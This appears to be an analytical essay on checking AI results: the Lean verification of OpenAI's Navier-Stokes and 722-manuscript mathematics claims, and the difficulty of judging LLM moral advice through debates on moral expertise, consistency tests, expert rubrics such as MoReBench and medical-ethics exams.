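Lean's website has a leaderboard for AI systems. New problems are carefully reviewed before they are added to the test, while a program verifies the solutions automatically.

Translating every statement by hand is slow, and companies increasingly use AI for this too, which researchers call autoformalisation. OpenAI did so for its most famous mathematical claim, announced on 8 September 2026. The claim concerns a problem, with a $1 million prize, about the Navier-Stokes equations, which engineers use to describe fluid flow. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop a solution, with another 17 for formalisation and verification, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

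In October, Hansen (2026) argued in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written proof. This is a serious criticism, but it needn't mean that the theorem is false. If the Lean *statement* is faithful to the problem, a proof that Lean accepts settles it, even if the written argument took another route or contains a mistake. But if Hansen is right, the Lean proof gives no assurance about the written argument, which is what mathematicians would learn from.

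Mathematicians are not learning much from the proof yet. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that they believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but find it very hard to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans".

Hansen also argues that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop running, which no program can solve in every case. The difficulty comes from the ambiguity of ordinary mathematical writing. The result is about translation in general, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from reading one Lean statement and confirming that it matches one theorem. It is a good reason to supervise machine translation, though a rather weak reason to distrust Lean.

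Lean cannot check whether a proved statement is the one people cared about. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. No proof checker could detect this, because it tests only whether a statement follows from the rules.

Lean can't check whether a result is original either. After OpenAI announced a result on the soficity problem, a question in group theory, a branch of algebra, the mathematician Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that the company's publicity had made human progress look stalled when two recent papers showed otherwise. But he thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper.

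### Verifiable and verified

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed the model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the resulting manuscripts into 372 families of related results. A specialist could check any of the 722 by reading its argument, but that doesn't mean anyone has done so.

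Information Age reported that OpenAI claimed Lean proofs for 300 of the main results. That is 42% of the 722 papers, the same share that Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) takes from OpenAI's repository. The other results had no such check when they were released, and OpenAI said that some of them might contain errors. Someone still needs to compare the Lean statements for the 300 with the papers' claims, since Lee warns that not all the formalisations are correct. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted about the release, has not endorsed the findings.

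Problems turned up within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, a plus where there should be a minus or the reverse. Retraction Watch reported that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some to repair proofs and others to correct a statement or clarify its conditions.

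The three withdrawals out of 722 cover only the errors found in the first day or so, when nobody could have read more than a small part of the collection, so they don't establish an error rate of 0.4%. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. He has called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. A full list of failures would help, because a model that usually reports failure deserves more trust than one that always produces a proof.

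Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found only seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The overall figure of 42% may therefore be a poor guide to any particular field. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That seems right, and the company would have given up little except a more impressive number.

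The backlog is likely to last. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, while Lee notes that experts can take years to review some long technical papers. Specialists also have to be willing to read the texts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and told reporters he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

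Srinivasa Ramanujan depended on the same goodwill in 1913, when he was unknown and wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who took the trouble to work through his ideas and invited him to England. A Lean proof needs much less goodwill, because Bauerschmidt could run the checker on a manuscript he despised, though he would still have to read the theorem's statement.

Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit with finding the sign error, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. OpenAI had good reasons to hope that the manuscripts were sound, since it had presented them a day earlier as an advance in human knowledge and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It withdrew them anyway, because an error in a proof can be shown even to someone who did not want to find it. Readers who disagree about whether Appiah or GPT-4 gives better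 moral advice have no comparable way to settle the question.

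## Whether ethics has experts to compare with

GPT-4's near-tie with Appiah is hard to interpret because no one knows how good Appiah is at moral judgment. Matching him is impressive if he is far better at it than most people, but less so if he is no better than a thoughtful neighbour. Meincke and colleagues couldn't determine which is true in the Wharton study because they had no separate measure of Appiah's moral judgment.

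### Knowing, arguing, judging and behaving

An expert in ethics might know a lot of moral philosophy, argue well about moral questions, judge correctly what people ought to do, or behave well. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A scholar may know everything Kant wrote about lying and have no useful advice for the man who hid his trust fund from his spouse. A good barrister could argue persuasively both that he should confess and that he should keep quiet. Someone who has never read any philosophy might see at once that he ought to confess, while hiding a large debt from their own spouse.

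Philosophers who ask whether moral experts exist usually mean people who judge correctly. Lohmar defines moral expertise as being significantly more reliable than the average person, and notes that philosophers have offered few positive arguments that anyone has it. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, separates "strong" experts, who are more likely to hold true moral beliefs, from "weak" ones, who are good at working out what follows from a belief. A weak expert could tell the man that if he thinks couples should decide together how much to work, he can't also think his secret is harmless, but it would take a strong expert to tell him whether couples should decide that together.

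A newspaper hires a columnist for a mixture of these abilities and for writing replies that people enjoy reading. Appiah's professorship is good evidence that he knows moral philosophy and argues well. His editors presumably trust his judgment too, but they have no test for it, and nobody expects them to check how he treats people in his own life.

### Singer's case for moral experts

In the mid-twentieth century, many leading moral philosophers thought it wasn't their job to tell people what to do. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgments express attitudes and can't be true or false, which leaves philosophers nothing to be experts about. C. D. Broad wrote in 1940 that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the public lacks. Peter Singer challenged this view in his article *Moral experts* (1972).

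One of Singer's examples was the decision whether to eat meat. In the version he reprinted in *Writings on an Ethical Life*, a person has the difficult task of gathering information, selecting what is relevant, combining it with a basic moral position, and watching for bias, since wanting a steak may influence their reasoning. People who know moral concepts and arguments and have plenty of time can therefore be expected to reach "a soundly based conclusion" more often than people who have neither. Singer cautiously inferred that moral expertise "would seem to be possible".

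The argument is plausible, but a conclusion can be soundly based without being right. Two people could follow Singer's procedure perfectly, start from different moral positions, and disagree about the steak. So the argument gives reason to expect that philosophers argue better than other people, but weaker reason to expect that they make better moral judgments.

Singer's later examples have the same limit. In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) describes much of his work as showing people that their moral beliefs conflict. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they don't condemn those who fail to save a child in a poor country at a similar cost. Singer wants them to change their minds about the distant child, but he acknowledges that someone could also become consistent by deciding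 that it is fine to let the nearby child drown. Almost everyone would say that this person has chosen badly, but seeing that takes moral judgment, while finding the conflict takes skill in argument.

He also points out that teachers don't grade philosophy essays by whether they agree with them. A student can earn top marks for defending a conclusion the examiner thinks is false, but an olympiad contestant can't earn the full seven points with a false conclusion. Grades in moral philosophy measure how well people argue, so a career built on them is only indirect evidence that someone can do more than argue well.

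### Why other experts are easier to spot

Singer also listed five marks of an ethical expert: sound reasoning, an understanding of moral concepts, a reasonable knowledge of the main ethical theories, knowledge of the relevant facts, and time to reflect. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks this sets the bar far too low. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, she said that undergraduates who had paid attention in an introductory course would qualify. Professors who easily qualify still disagree with their own colleagues, so some of them must be wrong.

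McGrath believes that moral questions have correct answers and that some people may be much better than others at finding them, but she doubts that the rest of us can tell who those people are. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, reconstructs the argument from her 2008 paper on moral expertise. The argument concerns hotly contested questions, not ones like whether robbery is wrong. The table applies each step to a weather forecaster and to an ethicist.

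| Step | Weather forecaster | Ethicist on a contested question |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders should defer to someone only if they have reason to think that person is more reliable than they are | Applies | Applies |
| An independent check could give them a reason | They can look out of the window | Anyone who scores the answers has to use moral judgment |
| Agreement among people who have studied the subject could also give them a reason | Forecasters mostly agree about tomorrow | Philosophers still disagree after long study |
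| So outsiders can identify the expert | Yes | Not in either of these ways |

Suppose one forecaster is right about rain on 85 days out of 100 and another on 65. Someone who knows nothing about air pressure can count the days and pick the better forecaster, even if the two use rival theories. McGrath's moral counterparts to these forecasters are Singer, who thinks suffering matters most, and the Harvard philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant. They will disagree on many questions. To count their successes, someone would first have to write down the right answers, which takes good moral judgment.

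Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, make the same point with two dermatologists who disagree about a mole. A biopsy can show whether the mole is cancerous. If they disagree about treatment instead, their profession's agreed standards of care may settle the matter.

The ethicist's column in the table can be challenged. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* describes considerable agreement among ethicists who advise hospitals. They agree, for instance, that patients capable of deciding may refuse all treatment, and that a relative deciding for a patient should choose what the patient would have wanted. This knowledge is useful, and a frightened family may lack it. But the profession has largely settled these questions, and people write to *The Ethicist* about cases that seem unsettled to them.

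McGrath also concedes that her contrast is a difference of degree. Unrest in a society is some evidence that the society is unjust, so morality does provide a little feedback. A few philosophers go further and propose judging advisers by what happens to people who take their advice, on the theory that good advice tends to improve people's lives. That could work for an adviser whom a whole village consults. It works less well when doing the right thing harms the person who does it. The man with the trust fund, for example, might rightly confess and lose his marriage as a result.

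Another objection is that the demand for an independent check is too strict, because nobody could meet it for their own moral judgment either. That may be a sound objection to general scepticism about ethics, but it doesn't make it any easier to find out how good Appiah's moral judgment is.

### The credentials problem

Michael Cholbi's credentials problem is that moral experts don't need other people's moral advice, while people who do need it don't know enough to tell whether an adviser is an expert. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) argues that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If so, a layperson would have to know which theory that is to check an adviser's credentials, and philosophers have disagreed about that for more than two thousand years.

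A simple calculation shows how bad the problem is. Suppose an adviser and a judge answer the same yes-or-no moral questions, which have right answers. The judge has no answer key, so she counts how often the adviser agrees with her. Let *p* be the probability that the adviser is right about a question and *q* the probability that the judge is. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The table compares an excellent adviser with a mediocre one.

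| How often the judge is right | Agreement with an adviser who is right 90% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 58% |
| 60% | 58% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 48% |

By the usual statistical standards, a judge who is right 90% of the time would notice the difference between the advisers after about fifty questions, while one who is right 60% of the time would need about a thousand. A judge who does no better than chance can never notice it, and one who does worse will prefer the mediocre adviser, so the people who most need an expert are the least able to identify one.

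The dilemma isn't absolute. Someone whose judgment is slightly better than chance can eventually identify an expert, and a group can do it sooner. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. On those assumptions, a hundred lay raters would make quite a good panel for comparing Appiah with GPT-4, if they were asked which advice was right rather than which was useful.

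Moral judgments within a society are not independent, because people learn their morals from many of the same sources and tend to make the same mistakes. Sherman discusses the philosopher Killoren's suggestion that most people throughout history probably found slavery acceptable. Sherman has doubts about the history, but if Killoren is right, a panel of 101 people from most past centuries would have endorsed slavery, and adding more members wouldn't have helped. A language model trained on people's writing may share their mistakes too, in which case its agreement with lay raters would overstate the quality of its moral judgment.

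### Replies to McGrath

Sherman defends the idea that some people's moral judgments deserve more trust than others'. His main objection to the alternative is that if nobody can identify experts and everyone's opinion counts equally, people ought to adopt the views of large majorities. Sherman tentatively sees nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but a 2014 Gallup poll found that a large majority of Americans disapproved of it. On that view, he would have to become confident that cloning is wrong merely because most people think so.

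He builds his reply on McGrath's earlier concession to another critic, Nathan King, that the abolitionists had good reason to think their own judgment was better than their opponents', because money from the slave trade was probably distorting the opponents' views. No independent check shows that money distorts *moral* judgment, but everyone knows that it distorts other kinds, so it would be odd if morality were the exception. Bad arguments and false beliefs about the facts also give outsiders reason to trust a judgment less, and outsiders can spot these without an independent check on the moral judgment itself.

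Sherman thinks this lets people who favour equal treatment for women, or same-sex marriage, regard their judgment on those issues as better than their opponents'. In her reply to King, McGrath had asked whether one side in any live controversy clearly relies on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. Sherman offers these two issues as examples, though he calls his case tentative. Still, he and McGrath agree that we can sometimes identify worse judges even if we can't identify the best ones.

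The principle gives moderate support to trusting a columnist. Appiah has no stake in the letter-writer's marriage, plenty of time to think, and long practice at spotting bad arguments, so he is more likely to give good advice than the letter-writer's brother, who may have something to gain. But GPT-4 has no stake in the marriage either, though its makers may have trained it to please, so freedom from bias gives Appiah little advantage over it.

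McGrath herself proposes another way to recognise a better judge. Someone who often disagrees with another person, but usually comes to accept that person's view after reflection and experience, has reason to trust them about current disagreements too. A long-time reader of *The Ethicist* could keep a record of how often this happens with the column. Pierson raised a historical version of this argument, that utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were ahead of their time on the treatment of animals and women. McGrath agreed that this counts in favour of utilitarianism, but noted that someone would have to compare its record with those of rival schools.

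Her argument still partly applies to these track records, because the people judging the advice rely on their present moral views. An adviser who is persuasive but not wise could also have as good a record as a wise one.

### How trained philosophers do

Some philosophers answer doubts about ordinary people's moral intuitions with the "expertise defence", as Rini calls it in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*. They argue that training makes professional philosophers' intuitions more reliable, as it does for mathematicians and physicists, so untrained people's errors don't count against the professionals. Rini thinks the comparison with physics holds up better than the one with mathematics. The defence is a claim about the effects of training, and researchers can test part of it without knowing the right answers to moral questions.

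One test looks for order effects, in which people judge a case differently depending on whether they see it before or after another case. The order shouldn't matter, so at least one of the verdicts must be unreliable. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers and reported in 2015 that the philosophers' judgments remained biased despite training, expertise and reflection. The scenarios were short and artificial, like the trolley problem, and a philosopher with a week to write a column might do better. But philosophical training ought to protect against order effects, so the result is awkward for the expertise defence.

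Schwitzgebel has also worked with Joshua Rust to study how ethics professors behave. Pierson raised a finding from this kind of research with McGrath: ethicists are more likely than other people to believe that one should donate to charity, but they don't donate more.

McGrath replied that doctors smoke outside hospitals, and nobody doubts their medical knowledge because of it. Broad similarly compared learning to act rightly from ethical theory with learning golf from the mathematics of a ball's flight. McGrath's reply works as a defence of the ethicists' judgment, since they may be right about charity but weak-willed or fond of their money. But people trust the smoking doctor because they have other evidence that doctors know medicine. They have much less such evidence about ethicists, so a professor who ignores her own conclusions gives outsiders a reason to wonder how firmly she believes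 them.

*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training and experience help people acquire it, but they differed about what it consists of, which makes it harder to tell what they agreed on. Their belief deserves some weight because they have seen more moral argument than anyone else, but astrologers probably believe in astrological expertise too, so the belief alone doesn't show that the expertise exists.

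### What a tie with a columnist shows

Appiah's reputation still counts for something. The *New York Times* chose him from a field of well-qualified people, and other philosophers have spent decades looking for holes in his arguments. He has also answered a great many letters. *Rethinking Moral Expertise* (Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, 2014) bases its account of expertise on tacit knowledge, the kind that people pick up by doing something and struggle to put into words. An experienced columnist may well have a feel for which detail in a letter matters, or for what the writer has left out. McGrath makes a similar point about hospital ethics advisers, who may need hundreds of hours of practice to get a certificate. She thinks this much experience with a particular type of case probably makes people more reliable about it.

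The evidence is better for some abilities than for others, though. Peer criticism is good at exposing bad arguments, but philosophers can criticise one another for decades without agreeing on a conclusion. Practice improves judgment mainly when people find out how their decisions turned out, which a hospital adviser often does but an advice columnist may not.

GPT-4's tie with Appiah shows that it matched one respected practitioner in how useful raters found its advice. The tie doesn't show how GPT-4 ranks in moral skill, because no scale of moral skill exists. Anyone can see how an olympiad score ranks among the contestants, but nobody can say whether Appiah is the best moral adviser in a hundred or about the fortieth. The one experiment that gave philosophers and laypeople the same task, by Kilov and colleagues, found no difference between them, although laypeople did the judging there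 too. If Appiah is no better than an ordinary adult at deciding what people should do, GPT-4 may have matched only an ordinary adult who writes very well.

Schuster and Kilov describe MedEthEx, an older computer system that learned medical ethics from the verdicts of a single professional ethicist. For each case, such as a patient refusing treatment, she rated how strongly each possible response bore on four duties and then said which response was right. The program found a rule that fitted her verdicts and applied it to new cases. But it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so even if it had worked perfectly, it would only have predicted what she would say.

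The Wharton comparison would depend less on one person if ten or twenty other ethicists and columnists, and some thoughtful members of the public, answered the same letters. The ratings would then show how far apart human advisers are and where GPT-4 falls among them. If raters scored the ethicists no higher than the members of the public, that would be a reason not to describe a tie with one ethicist as expert performance. The scores would still measure usefulness, however, so they would not settle whether the man with the trust fund ought to confess.

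## Tests of moral advice that do not rely on preference

Lean can reject a false proof without a correct one to compare it with. Similarly, some tests of moral advice can catch an adviser who contradicts himself, overlooks something important or breaks a rule that a whole profession accepts, whether or not readers liked the advice.

### Asking the same question more than once

If an adviser tells one man that he must confess a secret to his spouse, and tells another man in exactly the same situation that he must not, at least one of them has received bad advice. We can know this without knowing which one.

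Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, got contradictory advice on the trolley problem from ChatGPT when they opened a new conversation for each question and changed only the wording. For an experiment, they needed examples of advice for and against sacrificing one person to save five, so they didn't measure how often ChatGPT switched sides.

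In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put two dilemmas to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. One dilemma was whether to pull a lever that diverts a trolley from five people to one, and the other was whether to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. They asked each question 1,000 times in identical words and counted the replies of each type. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the chance that two replies to the same question would be of the same type.

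| Model and dilemma | Yes | No | Evasive | Refused | Chance that two replies match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, lever | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% | 33% |
| o1-mini, lever | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 98% |
| GPT-4o, bridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% | 80% |
| o1-mini, bridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% | 31% |

Pfeffer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning model, o1-mini, was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, meaning more willing to do whatever saves the most lives, and that its answers were more stable. It was more utilitarian in both dilemmas, but its answers were more stable only in the lever dilemma, and it was much less consistent than GPT-4o about the bridge. The researchers also told both models to state how many people would die, which may have encouraged them to reason in terms of numbers.

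Both models are now old, but a newer one has also given different answers when asked the same question again. *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 200 multiple-choice questions from medical question banks, asking each question three times in separate new chats. GPT-4o changed its answer on 30 questions and Claude on 19. One question was about which relationship between surgeons and industry was most ethical. In one chat Claude recommended letting a company pay for a surgeon and spouse to attend a course, because the course was educational. In another it rejected this option because paying for the spouse was an improper personal benefit, and recommended a company dinner instead.

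A harder version of the test adds material that shouldn't affect the judgment. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a finding by Shaw and colleagues (2026) that incidental emotional material could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even when the case was fairly clear.

A consistency test requires deciding which changes to a question shouldn't affect the answer. Rewording is an easy case. GPT-4o often answered yes to pulling the lever and never to pushing the man, but people disagree about whether that is a contradiction. A utilitarian will probably think so, since one person dies and five live in both cases. A follower of Kant will see an important difference, because pushing the man uses him as a tool. So beyond simple rewording, a consistency test depends on the tester's own moral views.

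Passing the test is also weak evidence of good judgment, since an adviser who answered "no" to everything would pass. Failing it doesn't put a model below human experts, because professional philosophers' judgments change with the order in which they read cases. None of these studies gave the same repeated questions to human experts, so the tests can find faults in a model but can't compare it with experts.

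### Rubrics written by philosophers

Experts can also list what a good answer should contain before they see any answers. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates. These experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and a second expert reviewed each list. In some scenarios a person wants advice, for instance about whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others the AI itself has to decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

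Each criterion has a weight from 3, for something critically important, to −3, for a serious fault. Suppose a philosopher wrote four criteria for the letter from the man with the secret trust fund. A good reply points out that his spouse has been making decisions without knowing the truth (3), suggests how to start the conversation (2), and responds to his family's advice to keep quiet (1). A bad reply helps him keep up the story that he is a consultant (−3). Ignoring the signs, the weights add up to 9. GPT-4's reply does only the first of the three good things and avoids the fault, so it earns 3 + 3 = 6 points out of 9, or 67%.

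This follows Chiu and colleagues' description of a scale on which the best possible response scores 100 and the worst scores 0. (The formula they print also subtracts points for each failure, which would give this reply 33%.)

A language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether a response meets each criterion. Chiu and colleagues compared 7,176 of its decisions with those of human experts. On a measure that penalises both wrongly awarded and wrongly withheld criteria, it scored at least 76 out of 100 for every group of responses they checked. That is accurate enough to compare models on average, but many individual decisions are still wrong.

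Chiu and colleagues mainly scored the reasoning that models produce before their final answer, or a summary of it when the company hides the original. Averaged over the fourteen models in their table, the reasoning satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against one another. (The paper's text gives lower averages.) The overall scores had almost no correlation with four well-known tests, including the AIME and a ranking of models by users' preferences, but with so few models the study could have missed a moderate correlation.

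The scores for reasoning may be a poor guide to the advice that users see. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied only 26.9% of the criteria about weighing considerations, the lowest of the fourteen models. But when Zhu and Lazar scored final answers on the same benchmark, it ranked first of thirteen models, with a score of 75.1.

Zhu and Lazar think that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. They asked models to write the criteria themselves, as the philosophers had. Claude Opus 4.6's lists contained 89% of the philosophers' points, weighted by importance, whereas its ordinary answers to the same cases had scored 70.9. They infer that models can identify the considerations that matter but leave some out of any one answer, which is often sensible when giving advice.

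Zhu and Lazar also objected to the wording of the criteria. The philosophers had been told to write criteria that most good responses would meet, but many combined several demands or required a point to be made in a particular way. Zhu and Lazar used GPT-5.4 to find and rewrite these, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to review the changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the 11,450 criteria, and the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

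The two models that did the rewriting were also among the thirteen that Zhu and Lazar scored, which could have favoured those two models, although neither gained much more than the average. A bigger problem is that Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on the new version, close to the 90.2 of Claude Opus 4.6. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models can organise moral considerations well. It could also mean that the new criteria are so general that almost any competent answer meets them, in which case scores have little room to rise.

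Human scores would help to decide between these explanations, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that without them we cannot tell whether a model's 60% is below, at or above the human level. The closest thing to an expert baseline is a small check by Chiu and colleagues. Experts wrote careful answers of about 500 words to thirty of the scenarios, and other experts wrote equally careful answers defending the opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. This suggests that good human answers also miss much of a rubric, but sixty short answers, written to test the scoring, are too few to rank models against philosophers.

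Replies that reached opposite conclusions received similar scores, as Chiu and colleagues intended, because they think many dilemmas have more than one defensible answer. The main question the rubrics leave open is whether a reply reached the right verdict. A philosopher who tells the man to confess and one who tells him to stay silent could both earn high marks if each discusses the right considerations, though a reply that forgot the doctor would lose marks.

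Chiu and colleagues removed some of this freedom in a separate set of 150 scenarios, where models had to reason within a named moral theory. Models averaged 65.9% on Kant's ethics, 64.8% on utilitarianism and 58.0% on Aristotle's virtue ethics. This tests Mintz-Woo's weak expertise, the skill of working out what follows from a moral belief, and is the closest a rubric comes to checking a proof. The test does not cover the choice of theory, much as Lean accepts any assumptions a user adds.

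### Medical ethics, where some answers are settled

Medicine has laws, professional codes and examinations, so some of its ethical questions have official answers. In one scenario by the medical ethicist and barrister Daniel Sokol, a surgeon has no insurance and a patient needs an operation fairly soon. The best of the four options is to refer the patient to a colleague, and the worst is to operate anyway. Britain's medical regulator requires doctors to have insurance, so the answer doesn't depend on preference.

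*Meet your new medical ethicist* (Sokol, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43 out of 44 on an honesty test of 22 real-life scenarios, for which six professors of medical ethics, all doctors, had chosen the best and worst options. The median among 139 fourth-year medical students was 41. Sokol, who co-wrote the test, ran it on o3 once and informally. Most people who take the test score close to the maximum, so a model could not outscore them by much.

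The study of 200 multiple-choice questions was larger and harder. Claude Sonnet 4 got 180 right and GPT-4o got 140, while the question banks' human users, mostly medical students and trainee orthopaedic surgeons, averaged about 71%, or 142. The companies that run the banks don't publish how they calculate the averages, so the researchers treated the comparison with people as descriptive only. They also note that nobody has validated such questions as measures of ethical reasoning. Some aren't really about ethics, such as one on how long doctors let patients talk before interrupting.

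When the models were wrong, they usually chose the wrong answer most popular with people. Claude did so on 17 of its 20 mistakes and GPT-4o on 37 of its 60. This pattern fits the worry that models share people's moral mistakes, though those wrong answers may simply be very tempting.

Official answers also cover only part of medical ethics. *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, a study of older models, used 1,248 difficult questions that three models had written. Twelve physicians each answered about a tenth of the questions. The physicians agreed with one another 55.9% of the time and with the models 57.9% of the time. On such questions, a model that always matched one physician would still often disagree with the others.

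Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, compared three models with the majority view of five physicians on 44 yes-or-no cases about patients' right to decide. The models and physicians answered independently. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was at most 0.4 for each model at first, and rose to between 0.73 and 0.82 after the researchers had repeatedly revised their prompts.

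The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers revised their prompts specifically to bring the models' answers closer to the physicians'. In one case, a teacher takes a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, but not urgently. Gemini answered yes when asked whether the surgeon could proceed, but no when the revised prompt asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". The new wording practically reveals that consent is the issue, which a doctor would want an adviser to notice unprompted.

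Examinations also reward familiarity with standard cases, so testers sometimes take a well-known case and change a detail that matters. In another of Mugu and colleagues' cases, a 79-year-old man with chest pain refuses to go to hospital, although he knows who and where he is. If a tester changed the case so that he was badly confused, the right answer would probably change, and an adviser that had only learned to respect refusals would get it wrong. A consistency test, by contrast, changes details that should not affect the answer.

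A study published in npj Digital Medicine in July 2025 tested models on altered cases. According to Mount Sinai's *Like Humans, AI Can Jump to Conclusions* (2025), even the most advanced models made "surprisingly simple mistakes" on complex medical-ethics scenarios. The researchers compared the errors to the quick, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman contrasted with slow analysis. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the method will probably stay useful longer than the result.

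### What happens after someone takes the advice

Good advice should usually leave people better off, or at least glad they took it. The studies of advice columns measured neither outcome, and Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge that they don't know how far anyone would have followed the advice.

A few studies come closer to testing moral advice without relying on preference. The conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories still had an effect two months later, but they concerned facts, not what someone ought to do. Cheng and colleagues' study of sycophantic models measured people's intentions towards others, which are closer to conduct than ratings of usefulness are, though people don't always do what they intend.

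Reflection would be easier to measure, because a researcher could ask people whether they still agree with the advice after they have had time to consider it. Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment gives one reason for caution, which is that people may not recognise how advice affects their judgment. They recruited 1,851 Americans and analysed the 767 who correctly remembered both the advice and its source. Most of these people judged the dilemma in line with the advice, but 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it.

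If participants had been right about how they would have judged without advice, those imagined judgments should have been about the same in every group. Instead, they also followed whichever advice each group had read. Only 67% thought that other participants would have judged the same without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. So when someone says straight after reading a reply that it matches what they believed all along, the reply may have influenced them.

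A better test would randomly assign people to receive opposite advice about the same dilemma, show them the best arguments for the other side, and ask for their view a month later. If each group still endorsed the advice it read first, endorsement would be a measure of the advice's influence. If both groups had moved towards the same conclusion, that would be some evidence for it, though they might share a prejudice.

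An outcome study could go further by randomly assigning people with real dilemmas to a model, a columnist or no adviser, and interviewing them six months later. It could also interview the other people involved, whom the lay ratings left out. The man with the trust fund might be relieved that he confessed while his spouse was miserable, or the reverse. Researchers would then have to decide how much each person's feelings counted, and whether a marriage that ended after an honest conversation was a bad outcome.

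### Checking GPT-4's reply to the trust-fund letter

Terwiesch and Meincke print the full reply to the trust-fund letter. It contains several kinds of claim, and a reader can check some of them much better than others.

| Kind of claim | Example from GPT-4's reply | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The doctor could have chosen to work less, "knowing there was a safety net" | Compare it with the letter |
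| Prediction | Open communication "paves the way for understanding and forgiveness" | Follow people who have confessed similar secrets |
| Consistency | Someone in this position should tell the truth | Ask again with the letter reworded or the roles reversed |
| Weighing of values | The spouse's claim to the truth matters more than his reasons for secrecy | No independent check |

GPT-4's argument about the long hours is weaker than it first appears, because its factual claim is shaky. The man wrote that he had repeatedly assured his spouse, a doctor, that the doctor didn't need to work because his income was secure and stable. The doctor loves the job and chose to keep working. So the doctor already knew there was a safety net, but not where the money came from or how little it depended on the man's working. The secret still matters, since a consultant can lose his clients.

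GPT-4 also reassured him that his partner's love did not depend on "the wealth you possess". The letter doesn't support this either, because the doctor has known all along that he had plenty of money coming in. It also suggested that he might have kept the secret to be loved for himself, but the only reason in the letter is that his family advised against telling. An attentive rater could have noticed this, but the study asked raters only how useful the advice was.

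The predictions are harder to test, though only for practical reasons. Researchers could follow couples in which one partner revealed a financial secret and record how many separated, how many said they had forgiven it, and whether confessing early helped. This wouldn't show what would happen in a particular marriage, but it could show that GPT-4 was too optimistic. Its reply presents forgiveness as the likely result without giving evidence.

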